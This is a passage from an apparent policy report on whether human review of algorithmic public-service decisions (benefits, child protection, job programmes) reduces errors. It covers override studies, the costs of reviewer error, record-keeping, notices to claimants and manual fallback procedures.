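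Nobody can observe how people in a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer estimated this from differences between caseworkers, some of whom sent very few people to programmes. The study could extend the pattern across caseworkers to an imaginary one who sent nobody, to estimate how everyone above a given score would have done without a programme. The estimate assumes that the pattern continues beyond the caseworkers observed.

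The caseworkers' employment rate on this measure was 1.3 percentage points below the algorithm's. Only 20% of them did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than random selection.

Rambjer also tested whether overrides increased total employment, which would have been a good reason to depart from a ranking based on need. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate seems to have lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. At 12 months the estimated effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Some programmes may take longer than 12 months to raise employment.

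The algorithm, which the service replaced in April 2023, classified 68% of outcomes correctly by the service's own measure, compared with 57% for random classification. Officials can therefore make a mediocre tool's results worse, even when they have met the person being assessed.

### What the Swedish override rate conceals

In Rambjer, caseworkers overrode the algorithm much more often when it recommended a programme (53.7%) than when it recommended independent search (9.3%). The average override rate was only 13.5% because the algorithm recommended independent search about ten times as often.

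The agency's rules affected both figures. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone from independent search to job-search assistance, the coaching programme. This requirement may have kept the 9.3% figure down. Some people the algorithm recommended for a programme weren't eligible because they already had a job lined up, so caseworkers were right to override it.

Override rates also depend on how researchers count overrides. The records didn't directly show each caseworker's decision, so Rambjer partly inferred it from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone recommended for intensive support could therefore count as an override if they found a job in the second week or were still on a waiting list.

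The reasons that caseworkers gave are more informative than the rate. They had to record one when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. The table compares the six-month employment rates of people then left to search independently with the average expected if everyone had searched that way:

| Reason for the override | People | Difference in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
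| Caseworker expected them to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Jobseeker was on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Caseworkers who overrode the algorithm because they knew about a job had information it lacked, and their overrides look sound. Those who expected someone to find work were also right more often than chance. People who declined help did very badly at finding work, although the caseworker could have assigned them to the programme anyway. The figures show that these overrides weren't based on good job prospects, though not that the programme would have found these people jobs.

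Overrides can also serve purposes other than employment. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers reduced the gap by assigning many more Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment among Swedish-born jobseekers then fell, with no clear change among immigrants. Agencies could reasonably disagree about whether those overrides were worthwhile, depending on whether they value equal access as well as employment.

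### Why the results differ between settings

The Colorado trial and the Swedish study mostly answer different questions. The trial tested whether officials do better with a tool than without one, while the Swedish study tested whether officials with a tool do better than the tool alone:

| Comparison | Colorado child protection | Swedish employment service |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool against officials without it | Less harm to children | Not tested |
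| Officials with the tool against the tool alone | Somewhat better, but not statistically significant | Worse on average |

A tool could therefore help officials even if their overrides made its results worse. Swedish caseworkers might have done even worse without any recommendation.

The work also differed in ways that could explain the second row. In Colorado, several people discussed each family, and they knew which facts the model didn't have. In Sweden, one caseworker made the assessment, usually without knowing whether the algorithm's recommendation was borderline or clear-cut, which made it harder to save overrides for doubtful cases. These explanations are reasonable, but neither study tested them directly. Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams and could not establish that larger ones prevented more harm.

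### What carries over to benefits, permits and shutoffs

For a benefits agency, the most useful result is that officials add more to a decision when they have relevant facts the model lacks. In Allegheny County those facts were in the caller's account and the original records, in Colorado they were in the allegation, and in Sweden the clearest example was a job about to start. A benefits officer who can phone an employer or read a payslip has a similar advantage, but one who sees only the wage record the model used probably doesn't.

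The low level of deference in child protection is less likely to carry over to factual checks on benefit claims. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, such as whether an engine has failed. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do, and the child-protection and employment tools all make such predictions. Checking whether a claimant earned too much last month is closer to diagnosis, so officials may defer more to a wage match than social workers do to a risk score.

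The consequences of following the machine also differ. An official who follows a high child-protection score sends an investigator, who can find that nothing is wrong, while one who follows a recommendation to end a benefit stops the money. Sweden's employment service is the closest of these settings to a benefits office, and jobseekers there who refuse a programme can lose benefits. But Rambjer studied decisions about who should receive help, not whose payments should stop. None of the four studies measured how many wrongful terminations officials prevent.

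There appears to be no comparable field study of permit decisions or utility shutoffs. Seattle tested CivCheck outside the live permit system, so no permit depended on the result.

A utility could adapt the Colorado design by showing its reviewers a model's ranking for only a random half of overdue accounts. It could then compare how many households in each half it wrongly disconnected. It would have to investigate a random sample of the disconnections itself, because if it relied on complaints, it would count a disconnection as correct whenever the household didn't complain.

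## Whether required human review reduces errors

The Social Science Research Council (2026) describes US bills that require a person to check AI decisions as a significant new trend, and reports that Washington State has passed one requiring review by a physician. The argument for these laws has four premises: reviewers can detect the machine's errors, they will act on what they detect, they will add fewer errors than they remove, and someone can hold them responsible for the result. The premise about added errors is easy to overlook because people tend to picture a reviewer who only corrects mistakes.

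### Detecting errors and acting on them

Evidence on whether people detect automated systems' errors is mixed. Child-protection workers in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow an algorithm's score when it was wrong, but students in a flight simulator followed about two-thirds of an automated aid's wrong instructions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. In one of his examples, London police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

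Green also gives a reason to expect human review to fail. An agency usually adopts a model because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the model is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer has only the information the model used, but much weaker when she has other information. For example, an official can see that a wage record belongs to another person with the same name without being a better forecaster than the model.

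Reviewers also can't detect errors in files they never receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although it did not test the reviewers. If a law requires review only when the AI recommends a denial, reviewers won't see the wrong approvals.

An agency may tell the public that its caseworkers will catch mistakes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers, who make the final decision. It calls this promise a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may treat the output as objective and must recognise the tool's errors for themselves. The paper analyses what could go wrong with Avola and does not report an actual failure.

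An official who notices an error may still let it stand. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a worry that if following a very accurate medical AI became the legal standard of care, a doctor who departed from it could be liable for any resulting injury. Doctors would stay in the process but defer more, and their skills would fade. The three legal scholars think this is some way off. In a benefits office, the pressure is more likely to come from procedure. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a form and a supervisor's signature, an official with a full queue has a reason to agree whenever she has a doubt she can't quickly resolve.

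### The errors that reviewers add

Suppose a system recommends 10,000 denials of a benefit and 500 of them are wrong. Officials review every file. They correct 30% of the wrong denials, but they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct ones:

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 500 | 350 |
| Wrong approvals | 0 | 190 |
| Total errors | 500 | 540 |

Review by these officials has increased the number of errors, even though they are 15 times as likely to reverse a wrong denial as a correct one. There are 19 correct denials for every wrong one, so they reverse about 19 correct denials for every 15 wrong ones. To reduce total errors, they would have to reverse less than about 1.6% of correct denials while still catching wrong ones at the same rate.

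Counting errors this way gives equal weight to a family wrongly losing its food money and a family wrongly receiving some, which few people would accept. In this example, the agency makes about 1.3 wrong approvals for each wrong denial it prevents, so even before counting the reviewers' pay, review is worthwhile only if a wrong denial is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong approval. If each review costs $15 and each wrong approval pays out $600 before the agency catches it at the next renewal, the reviews and wrong approvals together cost $264,000, or $1,760 for each wrong denial prevented. An agency could reasonably pay that to protect a household's only income, but might not to protect a small discount on a bus pass.

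The harm from each kind of error differs between permits and shutoffs. If the 10,000 files were applications for raised decks, a wrong denial would delay a homeowner, but a wrong approval could lead to an injury, so the same reviewers might do more harm than good. If the files were water accounts due for disconnection, a mistaken reversal would only make the utility wait longer for its money, and the case for review would be very strong.

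The trade-off also depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose the agency improves its model so that only 50 of the 10,000 denials are wrong, and officials' two reversal rates stay the same. Officials would then prevent 15 wrong denials and add 199 wrong approvals, or about 13 for each wrong denial prevented. They might reverse fewer denials as they came to trust the better model, but they would probably also catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. An agency should therefore recalculate the trade-off after every major change to the model.

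### Pooled evidence on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' performance in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can go into one average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis:

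| Average difference in performance (95% confidence interval) | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the 2024 analysis, people did better with AI than without it, which supports giving officials an AI tool. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. If that holds for benefits, required review is most likely to reduce accuracy in offices where the model is more accurate than officials, which are also the offices with the best reason to adopt one.

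These averages are not enough to decide the question for any particular agency. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. The outcomes included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and the averages do not count a wrong denial as worse than a wrong approval. The 2026 analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are a closer match for a fraud score. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring, but the 2026 figures need an independent check.

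In an exploratory result from the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. An agency could have software match the wage records and have the official phone the employer instead of rechecking the match. Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that such a split will work, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person creates a new hybrid system with its own problems. For instance, the official might stop phoning employers because she assumes the software has settled the matter. The agency therefore has to test the whole procedure.

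### Who takes the blame

Having a named official answer for the result is a benefit, but holding that official responsible for an error is fair only if they could have prevented it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human review arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid scapegoating reviewers.

Green's strongest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. The investigators should have checked further, but the department had chosen to give them a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

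Green calls this one of two ways oversight rules do harm. The other is that they legitimise bad tools. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court still allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and needs to be sound if it does, whatever discretion the judge has.

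If the law accepts a reviewer's signature as the safeguard, a benefits office doesn't have to fix a model that wrongly flags one claim in five. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. None required an agency to test before launch how well people and the algorithm worked together.

### Institutional oversight and the replies to Green

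Green wants the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, to be the main safeguard. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The more discretion a decision needs, or the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be ruled out however accurate they were. An agency that plans to rely on human oversight would have to show that it works, starting with laboratory tests on ordinary people and then on practitioners. It would also have to keep monitoring after launch.

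The public or an elected body must then approve the plan. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. An agency with a wage-matching system would have to estimate how many wrong denials its officials catch and how many correct ones they reverse, then defend those figures at a public meeting.

US federal agencies must already follow minimum practices for AI or stop using it. Friedler and Selbst (2025) stress in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the Trump memorandum kept this rule from the Biden one. The rule makes the agency answerable as well as the caseworker, but the safeguards don't require public approval in advance or proof that reviewers catch errors.

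The strongest evidence against Green's argument is the Colorado trial, which Grimon and Mills published after his article. They present it as evidence that people and algorithms can complement each other. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Extra information helped predict these judges' decisions but not the weaker judges' decisions, which suggests that the better judges used it well.

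So Green's negative conclusion is too broad, though these results don't show that the average reviewer helps. Research supporting either position is also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of the research as conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, another reply to Green, accepts much of Green's evidence but keeps the requirement for human review. It treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard that risks becoming an "illusion of control" unless someone specifies the conditions it needs. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Green doesn't want to leave algorithms unsupervised either. A city council that approves an algorithm can't tell when a wage match belongs to the wrong person, so somebody still has to check individual files. The dispute is over whether an agency may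 count that reviewer as a safeguard before showing that the reviewer catches errors, and Green is right that it shouldn't.

Testing a tool to his standard takes months, however, and meanwhile officials keep deciding without it and making their own mistakes. A small monitored trial would often be more sensible than a full public process for a tool that only speeds up approvals, but the agency should still bear the burden of proof for one that recommends ending benefits.

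### Making reviewers less deferential

A good measure against deference to AI helps officials catch a larger share of wrong denials without leading them to reverse a larger share of correct ones. Several common proposals address only the share of wrong denials caught.

**Judging before seeing the output** means that the official records a provisional decision, then sees the machine's recommendation and can change the decision. Of the six measures here, this has the best direct evidence. Green cites two experiments in which prompts of this kind improved how people worked with algorithms, though he presents the approach as a promising direction that needs more research. Comparing the two answers takes time. If it adds three minutes to each file, 10,000 files take another 500 hours. Officials in a hurry may enter a placeholder and wait for the machine's answer, and others may stick to their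 first view even when the machine's advice is good. The measure also fails if officials know that every file they receive is a recommended denial, so the agency needs control cases like DWP's.

**Showing evidence before a score.** In this approach, the official reads the payslips, the wage record and the claimant's letter first, and sees the score later or not at all. Green thinks tools that support a decision without recommending one are promising. The labelling experiment described earlier found smaller losses, though not clearly zero, when raters saw AI-selected evidence without a verdict. But an AI that selects the evidence may leave out the letter that proves the claimant lost her job, and studies that Green cites found that people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. Officials therefore need the original file, which takes longer to read than a summary.

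The AI's explanations are a poor substitute for that file. Green cites studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. These findings can both be true because, if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often raises their average performance but also makes them worse at catching its errors.

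**Inserting known errors.** An agency can put files with a deliberately wrong recommendation into the queue and count how many the officials catch. This would also give officials a reason to keep checking when real errors are rare. The evidence for this effect is indirect, because the experiments used planted errors to measure deference, not to reduce it. If officials catch 6 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, while catching 60 of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 24% to 37%. Reviewing 200 files at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. If officials learn to recognise the test files, or if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the agency would overestimate how many real errors its officials catch. It must also make sure that no test file triggers a letter to a real person.

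In a random audit, a second official decides a random sample of finished cases from scratch, without seeing the AI's output or the first official's decision. In the example above, 350 of the 9,660 denials that remain after review are wrong, so an audit of 400 would find about 14 errors. It would take 133 hours and give an estimated error rate between 2% and 6%. The agency should audit reversals separately, because more than half of them are wrong and there are only 340, so a random sample of all cases would include very few.

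Audits are a well-established way to estimate an error rate, but that doesn't show that they make officials less deferential to the AI. They find mistakes after the household has lost its money, and they miss any mistake that a second official would also make from the same incomplete file. They also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes separate layers of oversight for this reason. In its hiring example, the person handling an applicant can ignore the AI's evaluation, while staff who monitor the whole system can switch it off when it transcribes some applicants' speech badly.

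**Training on the specific system.** Officials learn what the score means and where this system tends to fail, for instance on common surnames or jobs that ended within a week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, which is sensible advice but not a test result. According to Green, research shows that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. A general warning probably helps even less, since the flight simulator students had been told that their aid could fail. In the day it takes to train 50 caseworkers, they could have reviewed about 1,000 files, and the agency has to repeat the training when the model changes. Training can also backfire if officials look only for the errors covered in the course, or become so suspicious that they reverse more correct denials.

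*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the EU for placing the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on vendors, because the bias also has organisational and motivational causes that vendors don't control. For example, a vendor that adds an on-screen warning still can't lower a caseworker's quota.

**Removing penalties for overrides.** Managers stop counting overrides against officials and stop requiring extra paperwork for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding carry no career penalty, but this too is advice, not a trial result. The risk is that officials will reverse more correct denials as well as more wrong ones. Suppose they now catch 45% of the wrong denials but also reverse 4% of the correct ones. Wrong denials fall from 350 to 275, but wrong approvals double from 190 to 380, so total errors rise from 540 to 655. For food benefits,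 the agency might still prefer that result, which adds about 2.5 wrong approvals for each additional household protected from a wrong denial.

Green lists written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the practices researchers should evaluate. Both might prevent careless reversals, but they also make it easier to agree with the AI than to override it. An agency can avoid favoring agreement by asking for the same short reason whether the official agrees or disagrees, and by judging officials on audits that count both wrongly accepted and wrongly overridden recommendations. Writing the reason takes a minute or two per file, and the requirement will fail if officials paste in the same sentence each time.

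## Records, notices and explanations

An agency needs three records of an AI-informed decision because different people use each one. Managers and auditors use the system file to check what the AI is for, how well it works and who approved it. Appeal officers and courts use the case file to see how an official decided one person's case. The affected person gets a notice with the reasons for the decision and a way to challenge it.

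Suppose the letter proving that Anna Bakker left her warehouse job never reached her file, so a careful officer accepts the AI's recommendation to end her housing benefit. The system file might show that 98% of wage matches are right, but that wouldn't help Anna. The case file would show which wage record the officer relied on, but it could run to dozens of pages and she would have to ask for it. If the notice named the warehouse, she could correct the mistake with a phone call. An auditor couldn't work out the system's error rate from notices, though, because many people who receive a wrong one never reply.

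### The system file

The impact assessment in the US memorandum M-25-21 is a reasonable outline for a system file. An agency must complete it before deploying high-impact AI and update it periodically. Vought lists seven parts, shown here with examples for a wage-matching system:

| Part | What the agency must document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use and expected benefit, compared with the existing process | Finds unreported jobs in two weeks instead of three months |
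| Data | Where the data came from, how the agency prepared it and whether it suits the purpose | Employers report monthly, so a job that lasted a week can look current |
| Impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harm | More false matches for people with two surnames |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and what happens after a major change | Every six months, and whenever the vendor retrains the model |
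| Cost | Direct costs and expected savings | Reviewers' pay as well as the software licence |
| Independent review | Concerns raised by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI | Nobody has tested how many false matches officers catch |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the risk | The head of the benefits programme |

The signature is valuable because it makes someone above the caseworker answerable for the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The independent review is weaker than its name suggests because the reviewer works for the same agency and the memorandum doesn't let them block the system. But their comments go to the official who signs,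 who then can't claim ignorance of the problem.

The memorandum also doesn't require the agency to publish the assessment, or to state in it what share of errors its officials catch. An agency that relies on human review should include that figure, because without it the person signing can't know how much risk remains.

Canada's departments must publish their completed questionnaires on a government website before launch. At impact level II and above, they must also get a peer review and publish either the full review or a plain-language summary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) calls for at least one expert at levels II and III and two at level IV, normally with five years' relevant experience. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It also advises choosing experts from outside the department, who can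 come from universities, advocacy groups, other government bodies or private companies.

The reviewer should first check the department's answers and confirm the impact level. If the answers don't match the evidence, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. This check could reveal that a team has scored its fraud model at level II instead of level III.

Peer review has limits too. The department chooses the reviewer and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results. If the department publishes only a summary, the department writes it in consultation with the reviewer. Canada's arrangement is still better for the public than the American one, because an advocacy group can read the published answers and point out what the department missed. Systems that predate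 the June 2025 amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a vendor's newsletter.

### The case file

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that detailed reasoning about the information and data behind a decision is a precondition for any kind of human review. An appeal officer who knows only that a colleague "considered all the evidence" has to start again. For an adverse decision, the minimum record should have eight fields, filled in here for Anna:

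| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of Anna's claim and of the wage record as it stood on 4 May |
| System version | Wage-match model 3.2, with a cut-off of 0.80 |
| Output | "End benefit", score 0.91 |
| Evidence consulted | Wage record, identity documents and tenancy agreement; no contact with the employer |
| Reviewer | Benefits officer, staff number 4471 |
| Time | Opened at 10:42 and decided at 11:01 on 6 May |
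| Decision | Agreed with the output |
| Reasons | Name, birth date and citizen number match; no end date for the job; pay is above the limit |

The agency has to keep a copy of the inputs because the database will change. If the warehouse adds an end date in June, an appeal officer who looks at the live record in July may think the first officer ignored it. The agency needs the version number for the same reason, but it is useful only if someone can still run that version. In Canada, the 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires that every released version of a vendor's software be delivered to the department and kept safe so that it remains available for this purpose.

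The times show that the officer had the file open for 19 minutes. They don't prove that she read it, but if an officer closed a file within 40 seconds of opening it, it would be hard to present that as meaningful review.

The case file can also be used to tell claimants about a flag, which employees can't do under DWP's blinding. Software can store the score where the employee can't see it, then add it to the case file and the notice after the employee has decided. This keeps the first review independent.

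### Why agreement needs reasons too

Many agencies would probably ask for reasons only when an official overrides the AI, because overrides look like exceptions. According to the Government of Canada's comparison of the old and new wording, the 2024 draft of Canada's amended directive would require departments to document overrides and use them to find problems, but has no similar requirement for cases where officials agree with the AI. The law firm DLA Piper likewise recommends recording and analysing overrides.

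Suppose an official reviews 21 files a day and doubts the AI's recommendation on four of them. If she has to fill out a ten-minute form for each override, acting on all four doubts takes 40 minutes and leaves her two files behind, while agreeing takes no extra time. If she instead has to write a two-minute reason for every file, whatever she decides, she spends 42 minutes a day on them. The total is almost the same, but she no longer saves time by agreeing.

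Because the rule requires reasons only when officials override the system, it also misses wrongful denials that they approve. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommended denials, officials had agreed with the system in all 350 wrongful denials that remained after review. The agency would have no explanation for any of those households, and it could not tell whether an official had considered the file carefully or just clicked to agree.

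When reviewers agree with the system, their recorded reason should identify the evidence. An entry such as "no end date in the wage record" gives the next official something to check, whereas "agree with system" only repeats the decision.

### Duties to notify and explain

None of the memorandum's seven minimum practices requires a US agency to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. An agency running a pilot should, when possible, give people enough notice to choose whether to take part, but this protection ends when the pilot becomes a full programme. Welfare recipients still have the right to detailed reasons under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, but a letter could give those reasons without mentioning AI.

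Canada requires a notice before the decision and an explanation afterwards, and both depend on the impact level:

| | 2023 directive | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at level I | None | Plain-language notice through every channel the service uses |
| Notice at level II | Plain-language notice through every channel | The same |
| Notice at levels III and IV | The same, plus online documentation about the system | The same, plus directions to a published explanation |
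| Explanation at the lowest level | Published for common results | Published for the system in general |
| Explanation at higher levels | Sent to the person with any refusal of a benefit or service | Sent with any refusal from level II up, including the main factors and how officers used the output |

The draft's last requirement is the most useful for Anna. If officers must explain how they used the output, they can't just click to approve it and then say only that a human made the decision. The final 2025 wording may differ from the draft.

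Australia's transparency duty for automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this requires on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be.

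The Austrian court had also asked about checking that the information is accurate and consistent with the score, according to the adviser's opinion in CJEU's *Affaire C‑203/22* (2025). Such checks matter because a company can write a neat explanation that has little to do with what its system did. With a proper case file, a court could compare the explanation with the stored inputs and output.

The ruling helps only if the decision counts as automated, and an agency whose officials review every case will say that its decisions are not. Article 86 of the AI Act should help more people in this position. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a right to explanation of individual decision-making. It covers significant decisions that an agency bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if an official signs them. The person affected can ask what role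 the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right depends on the high-risk category, whose duties now start in December 2027, so claimants may not be able to rely on it before then.

The Dutch regulator's 2026 draft guidelines distinguish a general explanation, which people usually get before the decision, from a specific one about their own case. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* gives the purpose as letting people check the data and challenge the decision. A good notice would let people do both, which a general explanation alone would not.

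### Two notices for Anna Bakker

An agency could send Anna this letter:

> We have reviewed your housing benefit and found that you no longer qualify. We based this decision on the scheme's rules and the information available to us, with the help of automated tools. Your payments will end on 1 June. You may appeal within 30 days.

The letter is polite, mentions automation and offers an appeal, but Anna can't tell what she is supposed to have done. She might send proof of her rent, which nobody disputes. An adequate notice would be longer:

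> We plan to refuse your housing benefit from 1 June because we believe you have a job that pays more than the limit. The national wage database lists you as an employee of Noord Warehousing since 3 March, earning €2,100 a month. It shows no end date. If this job has ended and you have no other income, you still qualify. An AI system compared the database with your claim and recommended refusing the benefit. A benefits officer (staff number 4471) checked your identity details and the wage record, and agreed. She did not contact the warehouse. If any of this is wrong, please call the number above by 20 May and ask for the review team. You will speak to an officer who has not worked on your case and can cancel this decision. A final payslip or a letter from the warehouse would help, but call us even if you have neither. We will keep paying you until the officer has decided.

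The second letter gives Anna the disputed fact and its source, so she can say at once that she left the job. The sentence about the end date shows which change would alter the result, as the EU Court suggested. Agencies may dislike admitting that nobody contacted the warehouse, but without that admission Anna might assume that someone had checked and that arguing was pointless.

### Trade secrets, gaming, privacy and staff time

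Anna's notice contains a wage record and no formula, so vendors' objection that explanations reveal trade secrets doesn't apply to it. Auditors and courts may need more information. Canada's 2023 directive keeps the government's right to test proprietary software for an audit or court case and to authorise outside reviewers, with safeguards against disclosure. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the EU Court said that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An agency should write similar access into its contract, because it will have little bargaining power after it buys.

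Fraud teams have a stronger objection. If letters revealed that the model flags bank accounts opened within a week of a claim, fraudsters would wait eight days before claiming. M-25-21 lists deliberate manipulation among the risks of AI, and Canada's questionnaire includes a question about exploitation of the system. An agency can reasonably leave such a signal out of the letter if the signal only selected the claim for review. But it should disclose every fact it uses to refuse the claim. If it can't justify a refusal without the secret signal, it doesn't have enough evidence to refuse. The appeal officer should see the signal either way. An honest claimant still couldn't challenge a delay caused by a secret signal, which is a good reason to keep such delays short.

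A detailed notice can compromise someone else's privacy. If the wage record belongs to another Anna Bakker, the letter reveals that woman's employer and pay to a stranger. The agency could name the employer but leave out the exact pay, and Anna could still say that she never worked there. The agency should also limit who can open the case file, and it should delete the copied data once the periods for appeals and audits have passed. Published system files contain less personal data, but Canada's departments must still have privacy officials check the questionnaire before publication.

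Finally, keeping records takes time that officials could spend on the evidence. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from the EDPS in which advisers had the authority to override a system but often couldn't intervene effectively, partly because of excessive workloads. A long form would add to those workloads. But software can fill in every field of the case record except the evidence consulted, the decision and the reasons, and can draft the notice from those entries. At two minutes a file, writing reasons for 10,000 adverse decisions takes about 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one official's time. That is about a tenth of the 3,300 hours needed to review the same files at 20 minutes each. An automatic log would be enough for a tool that only sorts fence permits by type.

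## Manual fallback when the AI fails or is withdrawn

Manual fallback is a staffed procedure for deciding cases without the AI when it fails, is withdrawn or is unsuitable for a person's case. A benefits office that relies on an AI system may need this procedure if the software crashes, a court forbids its use, or staff discover that it has been giving wrong answers.

Several other safeguards look similar but do different jobs. Suppose that on Monday a vendor's update makes a wage-matching system treat every finished job as current, so it recommends ending hundreds of benefits:

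| Safeguard | What happens on Monday | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system blocks all terminations once it has recommended too many | Nobody decides the blocked cases |
| Backup server | A second machine runs the same faulty software | Everything, because a spare machine helps only when the first one breaks |
| Appeal | A claimant challenges the decision to end her benefit | Claimants who don't appeal get no help |
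| Choice of a human channel | A claimant applies by phone or on paper | An employee may still enter her details into the same system |
| Manual fallback | Officers decide cases from payslips and wage records | They work more slowly, so a queue forms |

People can also need a fallback when nothing has broken. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* describes an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. Many people could not get benefits because no human alternative was readily available. An officer who could check passports would have helped them in a way that a backup server could not.

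### What the rules require

Canada's rule comes closest to requiring a plan for an outage. Under the 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, departments need recovery strategies, business continuity plans and other security controls in case a level III or IV system becomes unavailable. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies count a decision to suspend the system as a possible cause of disruption, along with technical faults and cyberattacks. They are right to include suspensions, because a department that has withdrawn a discriminatory model can't fix the problem by restarting it.

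The rule doesn't mention staff who can decide cases by hand, so a department might plan only to restore the software. It also exempts levels I and II. The duty therefore doesn't cover a fraud score that drops to level II because of the deduction for safeguards, even though a crash would hold up just as many payments.

The continuity requirement may also be gone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting it as redundant because government security policy already covers continuity. The Government of Canada's draft text has no continuity requirement at any level, though the final 2025 wording may differ. Bitar and colleagues describe the security policy as protecting the continuity of "critical services". If that is right, the policy is a weaker substitute, because a department might not consider a small benefit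 critical.

In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out more ambitious principles, but they had no legal force. Its chapter on fallback calls for human help when a system fails or makes an error, with more staff where the system has more control over the outcome. If the system can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, help should be available immediately or before the harm occurs. The agency should maintain the fallback as long as it uses the system, and publish the average and longest waits.

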